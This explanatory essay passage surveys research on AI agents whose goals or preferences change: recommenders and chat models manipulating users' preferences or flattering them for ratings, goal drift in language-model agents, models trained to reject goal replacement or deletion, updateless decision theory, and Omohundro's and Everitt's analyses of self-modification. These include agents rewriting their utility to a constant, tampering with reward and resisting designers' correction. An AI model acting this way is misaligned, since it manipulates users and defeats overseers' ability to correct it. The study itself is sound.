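In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the AI can irreversibly switch a person's reward function. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher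 than the best available without it, such an AI will make the switch whenever it plans far enough ahead.

Looking only at the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that maximized his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every further step at −10. In a third example, a recommender system can offer clickbait, which pleases users at first but makes them lose trust in its recommendations.

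Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the AI:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI has even more freedom to manipulate, and converts Bob even with one step to plan |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock in early preferences, or make Derek miserable |
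| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the AI leaves the natural course of her preferences unchanged | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI offers clickbait, and is less capable |
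| Privileged reward | One that the designers judge correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All that she could have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes, as with Bob |

The last of these is one of their own proposals. From the policies that pass its test, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for some selves and worse for none. It resembles the cautious test for Leo's contract, which allowed a change only if none of his selves objected. Both favour inaction, and therefore whichever self benefits from inaction. If an AI steward applied the proposal to the nobleman, the older man's objection would stop the steward from signing anything, and the estate would pass to the older man, who would keep it.

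Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn to increase clicks roughly maximize real-time reward. Language models trained on people's comparisons of finished answers are closer to maximizing final reward, which may help explain why they flatter users. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that some models learned to manipulate susceptible users to get good ratings.

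Each of the eight objectives fails in a toy example, so none is safe everywhere, but these examples don't show how often each would fail in practice. The model also assumes that we know how people's preferences will change and what would happen if the AI did nothing. It can't directly represent what a person thinks about a change in their own preferences. Pettigrew's Giang, for instance, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. An assistant that helped him do so would be influencing his values in a direction he already wants.

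### Goal drift in language-model agents

The same questions arise when an AI agent's goal seems to change. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) tested this with language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. Each model's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, gave it the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news and emails favouring the other goal, but never a direct order to switch.

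The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, gave a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores across four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A firmer prompt, with an instruction to ignore everything but the one goal, greatly reduced the drift.

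In harder tests, the model had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested correctly in all 240 of its runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell some of the old stocks.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead filled the record with examples of the model giving nonsensical replies, drift rose with the number of examples. They suggest that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

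In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a similar simulation of a hospital emergency room.

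Drift may also reveal a goal that the agent already had. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked through 12 tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for breaking it. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini started with no violations but was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. Under the opposite rule it drifted little. Training had probably already given it a concern for security, which the comments brought out. This does not explain every case, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting users' privacy.

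Some apparent drift is only a change in how an agent pursues its goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over runs of around a thousand model calls, and between 96 and 100 per cent of their work stayed on the assigned goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter of a run, while its goal retention stayed at 100 per cent. Nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, often because someone had approved additions after the agent made its plan. Counting every departure from the plan as drift would put Nora in the same category as the midnight creature.

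Other agents lose track of their goals. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents whose later context no longer contains the intention from agents that still have the goal but have lost the link between it and the thing it concerns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, identifies compaction, the compression of an agent's record to save space, as one cause of drift. An agent that loses its instructions this way is more like the patient who forgets her test result than the nobleman who loses his ideals, and a note might help it. Researchers still have no standard way to tell these cases apart. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers lack a general criterion for when a goal has drifted.

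### Looking for a wish to keep a goal

None of these experiments tested whether an agent that foresaw a change in its goal would try to prevent it. Monday's creature loses its goal every midnight even though it badly wants to keep it, so drift does not show that an agent is indifferent to its goals. A model that sticks to its goal may just be following the instructions in front of it, without wanting to keep the goal. Arike and colleagues also studied only goals given in a prompt, which may work differently from any goals a model acquires in training.

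One of Menon and colleagues' tests looks more relevant. After a model had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, they rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have been holding on to the old goal, but they may also have missed the new one or copied their earlier actions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched, which is some evidence against a considered wish to keep the old goal.

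Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs, each starting from an empty prompt. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, even in a run where GPT-4o made more than 100 revisions. This stability doesn't clearly show that the models were protecting those values. The same underlying model wrote every version in a run, so it may have kept expressing the same values without trying to preserve them. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved.

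A better test would tell an agent that its goal is about to change and offer it a way to prevent this by giving something up, as the bank in the Philippines offered savers a way to lock their accounts. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) comes closest. Hao and Ho trained versions of five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its current running process or its goal. These statements expressed no preferences. They then described a plan to replace the model's goal and asked the model whether it approved.

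Models trained to identify with their goal rejected the plan 8 percentage points more often than the original models, the smallest of the five effects. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 points more likely to reject a plan to delete them. But when only three of five features could carry over to a new deployment, the goal-identified models ranked the goal first 46 points more often than the originals. They also approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical system in 95 per cent of answers, compared with 47 per cent for the originals. An agent that cared more about its goal than its own survival might well answer this way.

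These were single answers to hypothetical questions, however, and the models gave up nothing by rejecting the change. Hao and Ho had also taught them that replacing the goal would make them a different individual. The young nobleman similarly told his wife that he would be a different person if he lost his ideals, but he also signed away his estate.

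## A player facing an accurate predictor, and whether to act on the earlier judgment

The midnight creature disagreed with its earlier self because its goal changed. Iris wants only money, and wants it just as much every day. She updates in the ordinary way and maximizes expected value, so she has neither Leo's present bias nor Vera's taste for certainty. But she is about to play a game against someone who can predict her actions.

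On Monday, a rich stranger tells Iris that he will toss a fair coin on Tuesday. If it lands heads, he will ask her for $10 and give her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he will give her $100, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $10 after heads. He is honest, and for now we assume his predictions are always right.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
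| Plan to pay | −10 | +100 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 |
| Plan to refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Monday, Iris prefers the plan of paying. On Tuesday the coin lands heads and the stranger asks for his $10. Paying is now worth −10 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she would rather refuse. This is a conflict over the plan, because Monday's plan covered this situation. On Monday, she would have given up as much as $45 to force her later self to pay.

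*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) posed the problem with stakes of $100 and $10,000, which made the plan to pay worth $4,950. The player first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she couldn't have committed herself to paying, for example by signing a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused. She also knows the offer will never come again, so she can't be paying to build a reputation.

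Paying can be the better plan even if the stranger is sometimes wrong. If he is right with probability q, the plan to pay is worth 50q − 5 and the plan to refuse is worth 50(1 − q). Paying is therefore better whenever q is above 0.55, and a good judge of character might be that accurate.

### Where the consistency proof fails

The proof that the patient would follow her best plan needed each part of the plan's value to contain only one of its acts. If d(heads) is what Iris plans to do after heads, the value of her plan is

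V(d) = ½ × u(d(heads), heads) + ½ × u(d(heads), tails).

The same act appears in both parts. After heads, Iris considers only the first part, and the act that maximizes it does not maximize the total. Vera's plan also didn't divide into separate parts, because of how she valued gambles. Iris adds up her gains and losses in the ordinary way, but the stranger makes one part depend on the other.

Christiano discusses a second game, the *transparent Newcomb problem*. A player sees two transparent boxes. The small one always holds $1,000. The big one holds $10,000 if a very accurate predictor has foreseen that she would leave the small box whatever she saw in the big one, and otherwise it is empty. She may take the contents of one box or both. If the predictor is never wrong, her four possible plans turn out like this:

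| Plan | Big box | She goes home with |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the small box | Full | $10,000 |
| Take it only if the big box is empty | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take it only if the big box is full | Empty | Nothing |
| Always take it | Empty | $1,000 |

The third plan would not prove the predictor wrong, though it might appeal to someone who hopes to do so. She would find the big box empty and leave the small one, as she had planned.

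Once the player can see into the boxes, taking the small one gives her an extra $1,000 whether the big one is full or empty, so she should take it under causal decision theory. She should also take it under *evidential decision theory*, because she already knows what the boxes contain. That theory rates an act by what one should expect given that one does it. If she couldn't see into the big box, leaving the small one would be good evidence that the big one was full, so an evidential theorist would leave it. As Christiano notes, she would do better to close her eyes. Good's theorem about free information doesn't rule this out, because the predictor responds to what she would do if she looked.

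The proof also fails at another step in this game, because the player's plan affects which evidence she will see, whereas the patient's chance of a positive result was the same under every plan. If the predictor is never wrong, a player who plans never to take the small box always finds the big one full, so she never has to leave with nothing. Counterfactual mugging is more demanding, because a player who follows the best plan loses $10 half the time.

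Schwarz calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to choose it from a set of whole plans, and *implementable* if the agent could rationally follow it at each point. He finds that an attractive form of causal decision theory makes some plans choosable but not implementable in a sequence of choices that begins with a version of Newcomb's problem. Iris's plan to pay is clearly choosable on Monday, but it is disputed whether the plan is implementable after heads.

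### The argument from stability

*Updateless choice* means choosing the act that belongs to the plan judged best before the evidence came in. An updateless Iris knows that the coin has landed heads. She pays anyway, because paying after heads was part of the best plan on Monday. The main argument for choosing this way is that an agent that updates would want to rewrite itself so as not to:

1. On Monday, an agent that always acts on its latest credences can predict that it will refuse after heads. It therefore expects to gain nothing from the game.
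2. If it could rewrite itself so that it would pay, it would expect to gain $45, so it has a reason to do so.
3. It doesn't know which games of this kind it will face. Rather than rewrite itself for each one, it can adopt a general rule of doing whatever its present credences recommend as a plan for the situation it turns out to be in.

An agent that updates is therefore not reflectively stable. An updateless agent is, according to proofs that hold under certain assumptions.

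Someone might reply that refusing is the better choice by the standards of an agent that has seen heads. Defenders of updateless choice answer that any method of choosing looks good by its own standard. They think we should instead compare methods by the expected value of adopting them, as estimated by an agent deciding which to adopt. They add that very capable agents would probably have already rewritten themselves to choose this way, so anyone who wants to predict such agents should study updateless choice.

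This argument works well for Monday's Iris, but less well for Nesov's player, who has already seen how the coin landed. If she rewrote herself now to pay in this game, she would lose $100 and gain nothing. An agent rewrites itself using its current beliefs, so it would choose to pay in games that depend on coins it hasn't seen and to refuse in games it knows it has lost. The argument therefore supports being updateless from now on, but it doesn't show that an agent should act on credences it held before it had any chance to commit.

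The best rule also depends on which games the agent expects to play. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who rewards people who would refuse to pay the first one. Suppose the second predictor gives them $100, and p is Iris's credence on Monday that she will meet him instead of the first. A disposition to pay is then worth $45(1 − p) to her, and a disposition to refuse is worth $100p. She should prefer the disposition to pay only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. If p is higher, an updateless Iris who meets the first predictor will keep her $10.

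### What an agent gives up by not updating

Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, defines updatelessness as a commitment to maximize expected value from the perspective of one's prior. An agent can make this commitment completely, or it can update on some kinds of information and not others. Soto was responding to the suggestion that superintelligent AIs would easily avoid conflict with one another because they would all be updateless.

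One of his objections is that the prior may be a poor guide. An agent that settled its plans early may later act foolishly because those plans rested on a false belief. If it comes across an idea it had never considered, it may be unclear what its earlier plan requires.

He also argues that updatelessness can lead to conflict when two agents try to commit first. Suppose Iris and a rival both want the same contract, and each can insist on having it or give way. If only one insists, the one who insists gets 50 and the other gets 10. If both insist, each loses 100. Iris is 90 per cent confident that her rival will give way, so committing to insist has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. If she waits to see what her rival does, and her rival expects this, the rival will insist and Iris will get only 10. By her present credences, she should therefore commit before she learns more.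 If her rival reasons the same way, both commit and each loses 100.

Soto argues that a rival could still take advantage of an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because this decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped develop a related decision theory, disagreed that updateless agents would be afraid of learning. He argued that an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't disrupt its cooperation with its other possible selves. It therefore never needs to stay ignorant unless someone is specifically punishing it for what it knows.

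Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said he had exaggerated its fear of information to make the point clear to lay readers. He is concerned about how far an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will answer this differently, and he has seen no convincing argument that their answers will be compatible.

Yudkowsky's reply works for Iris and the stranger. An updateless player can look at the coin or into the boxes without losing anything, whereas the evidential theorist has to avoid looking. But the reply doesn't prevent the race to commit, because the two rivals are harmed by the plans they adopt, not by refusing to learn anything. Soto also accepts that someone who only wants to maximize expected value by her prior should be updateless. His objections are about how well such agents would do against each other, and they give Iris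 no reason to refuse.

### Why the later self might refuse

DiGiovanni gives Iris a reason to refuse to pay. He follows Hedden in holding that each time-slice should do what is best from its own perspective, and treats an earlier and a later self as two decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. If Monday's Iris can bind Tuesday's Iris to pay, she should. But merely intending that her later self will pay doesn't bind that self, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

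Suppose a player facing the transparent Newcomb problem resolves in advance to leave the small box. She may expect her later self to keep this resolution because doing so will be rational. DiGiovanni asks what her later self would gain by keeping it. The earlier self gains if the predictor foresees that she will leave the small box, but the later self can already see what is in both boxes.

He considers several replies:

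- *People often get their later selves to do things they don't feel like doing.* DiGiovanni thinks this works because the earlier self changes what the later one wants. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym would feel worse about going home, and someone who promised to keep a secret has a conscience. He finds it hard to imagine making himself feel worse about taking both boxes.
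- *The later self wants the money in the big box too.* She does, but if her earlier self didn't bind her, nothing she does now can make it more likely to be there.
- *The later self is choosing a policy, and leaving the small box is the policy that earns the most.* DiGiovanni replies that it earns the most only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know what the boxes contain. To choose from that perspective is already to assume that one should be updateless.

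The philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges this view with the case of *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. In the desert, you would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off your arm if you failed to pay. Carlsmith asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay.

DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you in the city. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She seems to have no reason to do it. But this comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. If he had rescued you only because he foresaw that your mother would burn the money, it would be less obvious that she should refuse.

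DiGiovanni accepts that it may be wise on Monday to convince yourself that updateless choice is rational, but he worries that people will then overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them. Someone might pay because she thinks she has committed herself, when she could in fact have decided otherwise. She would then lose the money without getting the benefit of a real commitment.

Another common response is that some games reward irrational people, so growing richer doesn't show that updateless players choose well. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also rejects the theory that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares and tries to explain why it has gained little acceptance in academic philosophy.

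### A loss whichever way the coin lands

In counterfactual mugging, the self who refuses at least benefits by keeping her $10. Defenders of updateless choice have devised a variant in which refusing doesn't benefit even her. Whichever way the coin lands, the stranger asks Iris for $10. He then gives her $100 if he predicts she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

Iris is certain to end up with $90 if she would pay in both cases, and with nothing if she would refuse in both. This is the strongest case for updateless choice, because always paying leaves her $90 better off in the actual world than always refusing, however the coin lands. She doesn't have to make a sacrifice for the sake of something that could have happened but didn't.

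DiGiovanni can reply that a loss like this results from two decisions by two agents, neither of whom controls both. After heads, whether Iris receives the $100 depends on what she would have done after tails, so refusing saves her $10 either way. She is in a prisoner's dilemma with the self who would have existed if the coin had landed tails. This reply is consistent, but it means that a player can follow his advice perfectly and be certain beforehand that she will do worse by her own standards than a player who ignores it.

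A different reply is that Iris can get the $90 without being updateless. She would reason the same way after heads as after tails, so if she pays after heads, she has strong evidence that she would also have paid after tails, and therefore that she will get the $100. An evidential decision theorist who has updated on the coin would therefore pay purely out of self-interest.

This reply is weaker if the two cases are less alike. If the stranger asks for $10 after heads but $20 after tails, the player's paying after heads is weaker evidence about what she would do after tails. A player who chooses a whole plan in advance still does well, because a plan to pay in either case leaves her with $90 after heads and $80 after tails.

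Either way, the variant doesn't settle the original game, where Iris receives nothing for paying after heads, however closely her choices are linked. One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem natural with a more realistic story. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery. The ticket has an even chance of winning $10,000, but it loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought you should pay him. Others noted that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again. Iris has neither reason to pay the stranger.

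### Caring about the selves who might have been

Updateless choice and DiGiovanni's view differ on how Iris should pursue what she wants. Christiano thinks the real question is what she wants. On his reading, a player who sees an empty big box stops caring about the possible selves who see a full one. Her preferences change much as the midnight creature's do, but the cause is new information rather than the time.

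He illustrates this with his own preferences. At seven in the morning, he thinks there is an even chance that a bell will ring at eight. If one of the two possible Pauls has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the one who hears the bell or the one who doesn't. A minute after eight, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the one who doesn't hear it.

Christiano changes the example to address the objection that only his beliefs have changed, since he cared about Paul all along and has now learned which possible morning is real. In the new version, a machine copies him at seven and sends the two copies to different cities, and a bell will ring in only one of the cities. Until eight, each copy is indifferent between the Paul in the city with the bell and the Paul in the silent one. When one copy hears the bell, he starts to care much more about the Paul who heard it, although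 both are real.

One could still say that each copy cared only about himself and didn't know which one he was. But before the copying, Paul knew there would be two of him and cared about both. By a minute past eight, the copy who has heard the bell cares mainly about one. Christiano accepts that this could be called a constant concern for "me", but then "me" refers to different things at different times. He thinks the two descriptions are equivalent. Likewise, Leo's formula stayed the same every day but referred to "now".

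We can apply this reading to Iris by supposing that, after heads, she gives what would have happened after tails a weight of c, compared with 1 for what actually happens. Paying is then worth

−10 + 100c,

so she should pay if c is above 0.1. If she cares equally about both cases, c is 1, and paying is still as attractive as it was on Monday. If she cares only about what actually happens, c is 0, and she should refuse. Knowing that the coin landed heads doesn't tell her what c should be.

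Many people would find a c of 0 natural when the money is for themselves, since their own future can't include the $100. Christiano thinks the answer is less clear for altruists. If the money would help other people, he thinks a rational player could still care about the people who would have existed had the coin landed tails, or could care only about those who exist.

An altruist may also have a more ordinary reason to leave the small box. Suppose the predictor runs two detailed simulations of the player, one where she sees a full box and one where she sees an empty box. A player who sees an empty box may then be in a simulation, and by leaving the small box she may help a real person outside get $10,000. A selfish player wouldn't care, and would take the $1,000 in case she was the real one. But a simulated player has to guess what the simulation is for, because some other predictor might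 be running it to reward people who take both boxes.

Christiano sees little force in the argument from stability for leaving the small box. An agent that expects to stop caring about its other possible selves has a reason to prevent the change. Once the change has happened, it has no reason to act as though it hadn't, just as Tuesday's creature has no reason to finish Monday's mural. Christiano still tentatively favours updateless choice because he cares altruistically about worlds that his observations seem to rule out, and partly because he is unsure whether the world he sees is the real one.

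One could deny that Iris's preferences change. She could say on both days that she wants as much money as possible in the real world, and the stranger's prediction is enough to explain why Monday's Iris wants to bind her later self. But even on this description, the equation still contains c, and someone who chose a different value for c wouldn't be misreading the evidence.

### Trades between possible selves

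Christiano thinks a player in the transparent Newcomb problem has an unusually good reason to stop her preferences from changing. Before she sees the boxes, she gives some weight to each self she might become, so her preferences are already a reasonable compromise between them. If her values were about to turn into either A or B at random, she should be willing to give something up to have them turn into a suitable mixture of A and B instead. Here she already has that mixture, and he argues that keeping it secures trades that benefit all of her possible selves.

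One reader replied that selves who could all gain from a trade are probably similar enough to make it anyway, if they follow evidential decision theory. For example, in the game where the stranger asks for $10 after either result, each possible Iris gives up $10 and gets $100, and she will pay if she thinks her counterpart would do the same.

The reader argued that preserving the earlier preferences also makes some selves give without getting anything back. In counterfactual mugging, the Iris who sees heads loses $10 so that the Iris who sees tails can gain $100. Monday's Iris approves because she might become either of them, but the one who sees heads is worse off.

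In the transparent Newcomb problem, it isn't even clear that anyone benefits. A player who sees a full box can take at least $10,000 whatever her other possible self would have done. If the self who sees an empty box would leave the small one, that only makes a self who sees a full box more likely to exist, and that self may not care how likely she was. The reader still thought it would be good to preserve the earlier preferences. But the case for doing so then rests mostly on how the earlier self weighs one later self's gain against another's loss, and the self who loses may weigh them differently.

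## A chess program that can rewrite its goal, and the argument for goal preservation

Monday's Iris would have paid to control what Tuesday's Iris did, but she couldn't directly alter her later self's mind. A program with access to its own code could. According to the argument for goal preservation, such a program would choose a later self that shares its current goal.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind his 2008 talk, gave the argument its best-known form. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. The argument can be set out like this:

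1. A sufficiently capable AI takes the actions it expects to achieve its goal best. A utility function can represent the goal.
2. The AI can change its own software or stop others from changing it, and it can predict what would follow.
3. Its later self will act on whatever utility function it has then.
4. A later self with a different utility function will usually achieve less by the standard of the present one.
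5. The AI judges these effects by its present utility function.
6. It will therefore usually keep its utility function and try to stop others from changing it.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because a later self that valued both games would play less chess.

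The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions. Omohundro lists three:

- An agent's utility function might refer to itself. For example, an agent might want the function stored inside it to have the value zero.
- The function might take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- The agent might add a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and show the new function to possible attackers so that they believe its threats.

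He later added that a system with very little money might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. In all these cases the fourth premise fails.

### Three ways to value a rewritten self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and looked for cases where it fails. Their main example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. At each step it submits a line of text, such as a move, and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is the reward it has just received, and its designers expect it to look for good moves. But because of a bug in the interface, one command replaces the program's utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1.

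In the model, every action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function its next self will have. An agent keeps its goal by choosing the same function again. In a second version, the agent chooses its next self's policy directly. Both versions let the agent make any change at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do. A proof that an agent won't misuse this power therefore also covers agents with less of it.

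Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it values a future in which it has changed. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function. It predicts its later actions as if its present policy would choose them all, whatever it rewrites.
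- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present function, but it predicts its later actions from the policies it will really have.

Let uₖ be the agent's utility function at step k, and hₖ everything it has done and observed up to then, leaving out its changes to itself. Let γ be an exponential discount factor. At step t, the three agents value an action as follows:

Hedonistic: E_old[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]

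Ignorant: E_old[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

Realistic: E_new[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

E_old is the expected value if the present policy chooses every later action, and E_new is the expected value if each later self follows its own policy.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program earns an average reward of 0.6 per step when it plays properly. Keeping its goal is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. A later self that scores every situation 1 has no reason to choose good moves, so suppose its average reward falls to 0.1.

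| | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

### What each agent does

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, the result is that no policy is better than always setting its utility to 1 (Theorem 14). No step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1 / (1 − γ), and the rewrite achieves that maximum. Afterwards, the program might act only to keep running and collecting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might be indifferent to being switched off.

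By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between two policies that make the same moves but install different successors at one point. It assumes that its successor will not affect its later moves, so it gives both policies the same value. The agent has no incentive to damage itself, but it may do so by accident.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every later policy will also choose actions that are best by that function. Suppose the program considers a successor that would play worse than the original policy after one of the opponent's possible replies. The value of installing this successor is the average over all possible replies, weighted by probability. The successor does no better after any other reply, so its average is lower and the program won't install it. The successor it does install is as good as the original,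 so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

The realistic program may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, perhaps to calculate the same moves faster. Theorem 16 also covers only the path the program actually follows. If the program always opens by moving its king's pawn, its successor might be hopeless in positions that arise only from other openings. With these two qualifications, the theorem shows that *every* best policy of a realistic agent is safe. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* best policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true of ignorant agents too.

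These results support a narrower version of Omohundro's argument. He expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to protect its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues show that this depends on the second and fifth premises. An ignorant agent doesn't foresee the effects of a rewrite, and a hedonistic agent doesn't judge them by its present utility function. Greater intelligence might remove the ignorance, but it would only make a hedonistic agent better at finding the bug. Everitt and colleagues concede that the claim that realistic agents do well by their original goals is nearly a tautology. They build the fifth premise into the definition of a realistic agent, so the theorem doesn't refute the view that rationality allows an agent to change its goal.

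The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The program's goal is to receive reward, so it might tamper with the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a similar weakness in a robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins, since it could increase the count without winning. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world.

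The proofs also assume that neither the world nor the agent's utility function responds to the rewriting. Omohundro's exceptions violate this assumption. For instance, attackers who back down when they see that the agent wants revenge are responding to its goal, much as the stranger responded to what Iris was disposed to do.

### Why the program may learn but not change how it learns

The chess program can learn a lot without modifying itself in the model's sense. Its policy takes in the whole history so far, so it can play differently against an opponent after fifty games. All its selves also share one belief function, ρ, which gives the probability of each possible observation given a history and an action. A later self applies the same ρ to a longer history, which is ordinary updating. The earlier self therefore wants its later self to act on what it has learned, as the patient did with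 her test result.

For example, suppose the program will play two games against an opponent who is equally likely to be careless or careful. In the first game it sets a trap, which a careless opponent falls into 80 per cent of the time and a careful one 20 per cent. In the second it can play a gambit, which always beats a careless opponent and always loses to a careful one, or a solid opening, which wins half the time. If the opponent fell into the trap, the program becomes 80 per cent confident that he is careless and plays the gambit. Otherwise it plays the solid opening. Before the match, it expects to win the second game with probability

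0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues don't let the agent change ρ. But suppose a software patch would leave the program's goal alone and make it start with a credence of only 0.1 that the opponent is careless. Seeing him fall into the trap would raise that credence to only about 0.31, so the program would always play the solid opening, which by its present beliefs wins with probability 0.5. A different patch might make it read the evidence backwards, so that it played the gambit only against opponents who had avoided the trap. By its present beliefs, its chance of winning would then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

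The program would resist both patches, although its later self would want to win just as much. The argument for goal preservation therefore implies that an agent would also protect its priors and methods of reasoning.

This can be a problem when the priors are wrong, because the program uses its present credences to judge a patch that would correct them. If nine opponents in ten are in fact careful, the first patch would raise the program's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.5, but the program would still expect the patch to do harm. Its designers might do better to show it records of past opponents. If ρ treats those records as reliable, the program will lower its own estimate, and its earlier self will not expect that change to do harm.

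The program may also discard some of the methods its designers gave it. Designers often make a learning system choose at random occasionally so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that random choices usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove them. Because the agent judges its methods by its present beliefs, it may drop one that was meant to correct those beliefs.

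### Learning what to want

A realistic agent with a badly specified goal will also resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal. Designers could have the agent learn its goal from people, but this may lead to the same problem. Everitt and colleagues note that if the agent's utility function itself changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The example also works with board games. Suppose a program thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to win at chess or at checkers. In an afternoon it can win one game of chess or three of checkers. It can also ask the owner first, and it will then value only the game he names.

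If it doesn't ask, it plays checkers, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to play chess half the time and checkers half the time. Judged by its present, evenly divided values, this is worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.

So the program doesn't ask. Suppose instead that it treats the answer as evidence about a goal that was fixed all along. If the owner says "chess", a win at chess counts in full, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The program would give up as much as 0.5 to ask. This is again the value of information, in this case about what the owner wants.

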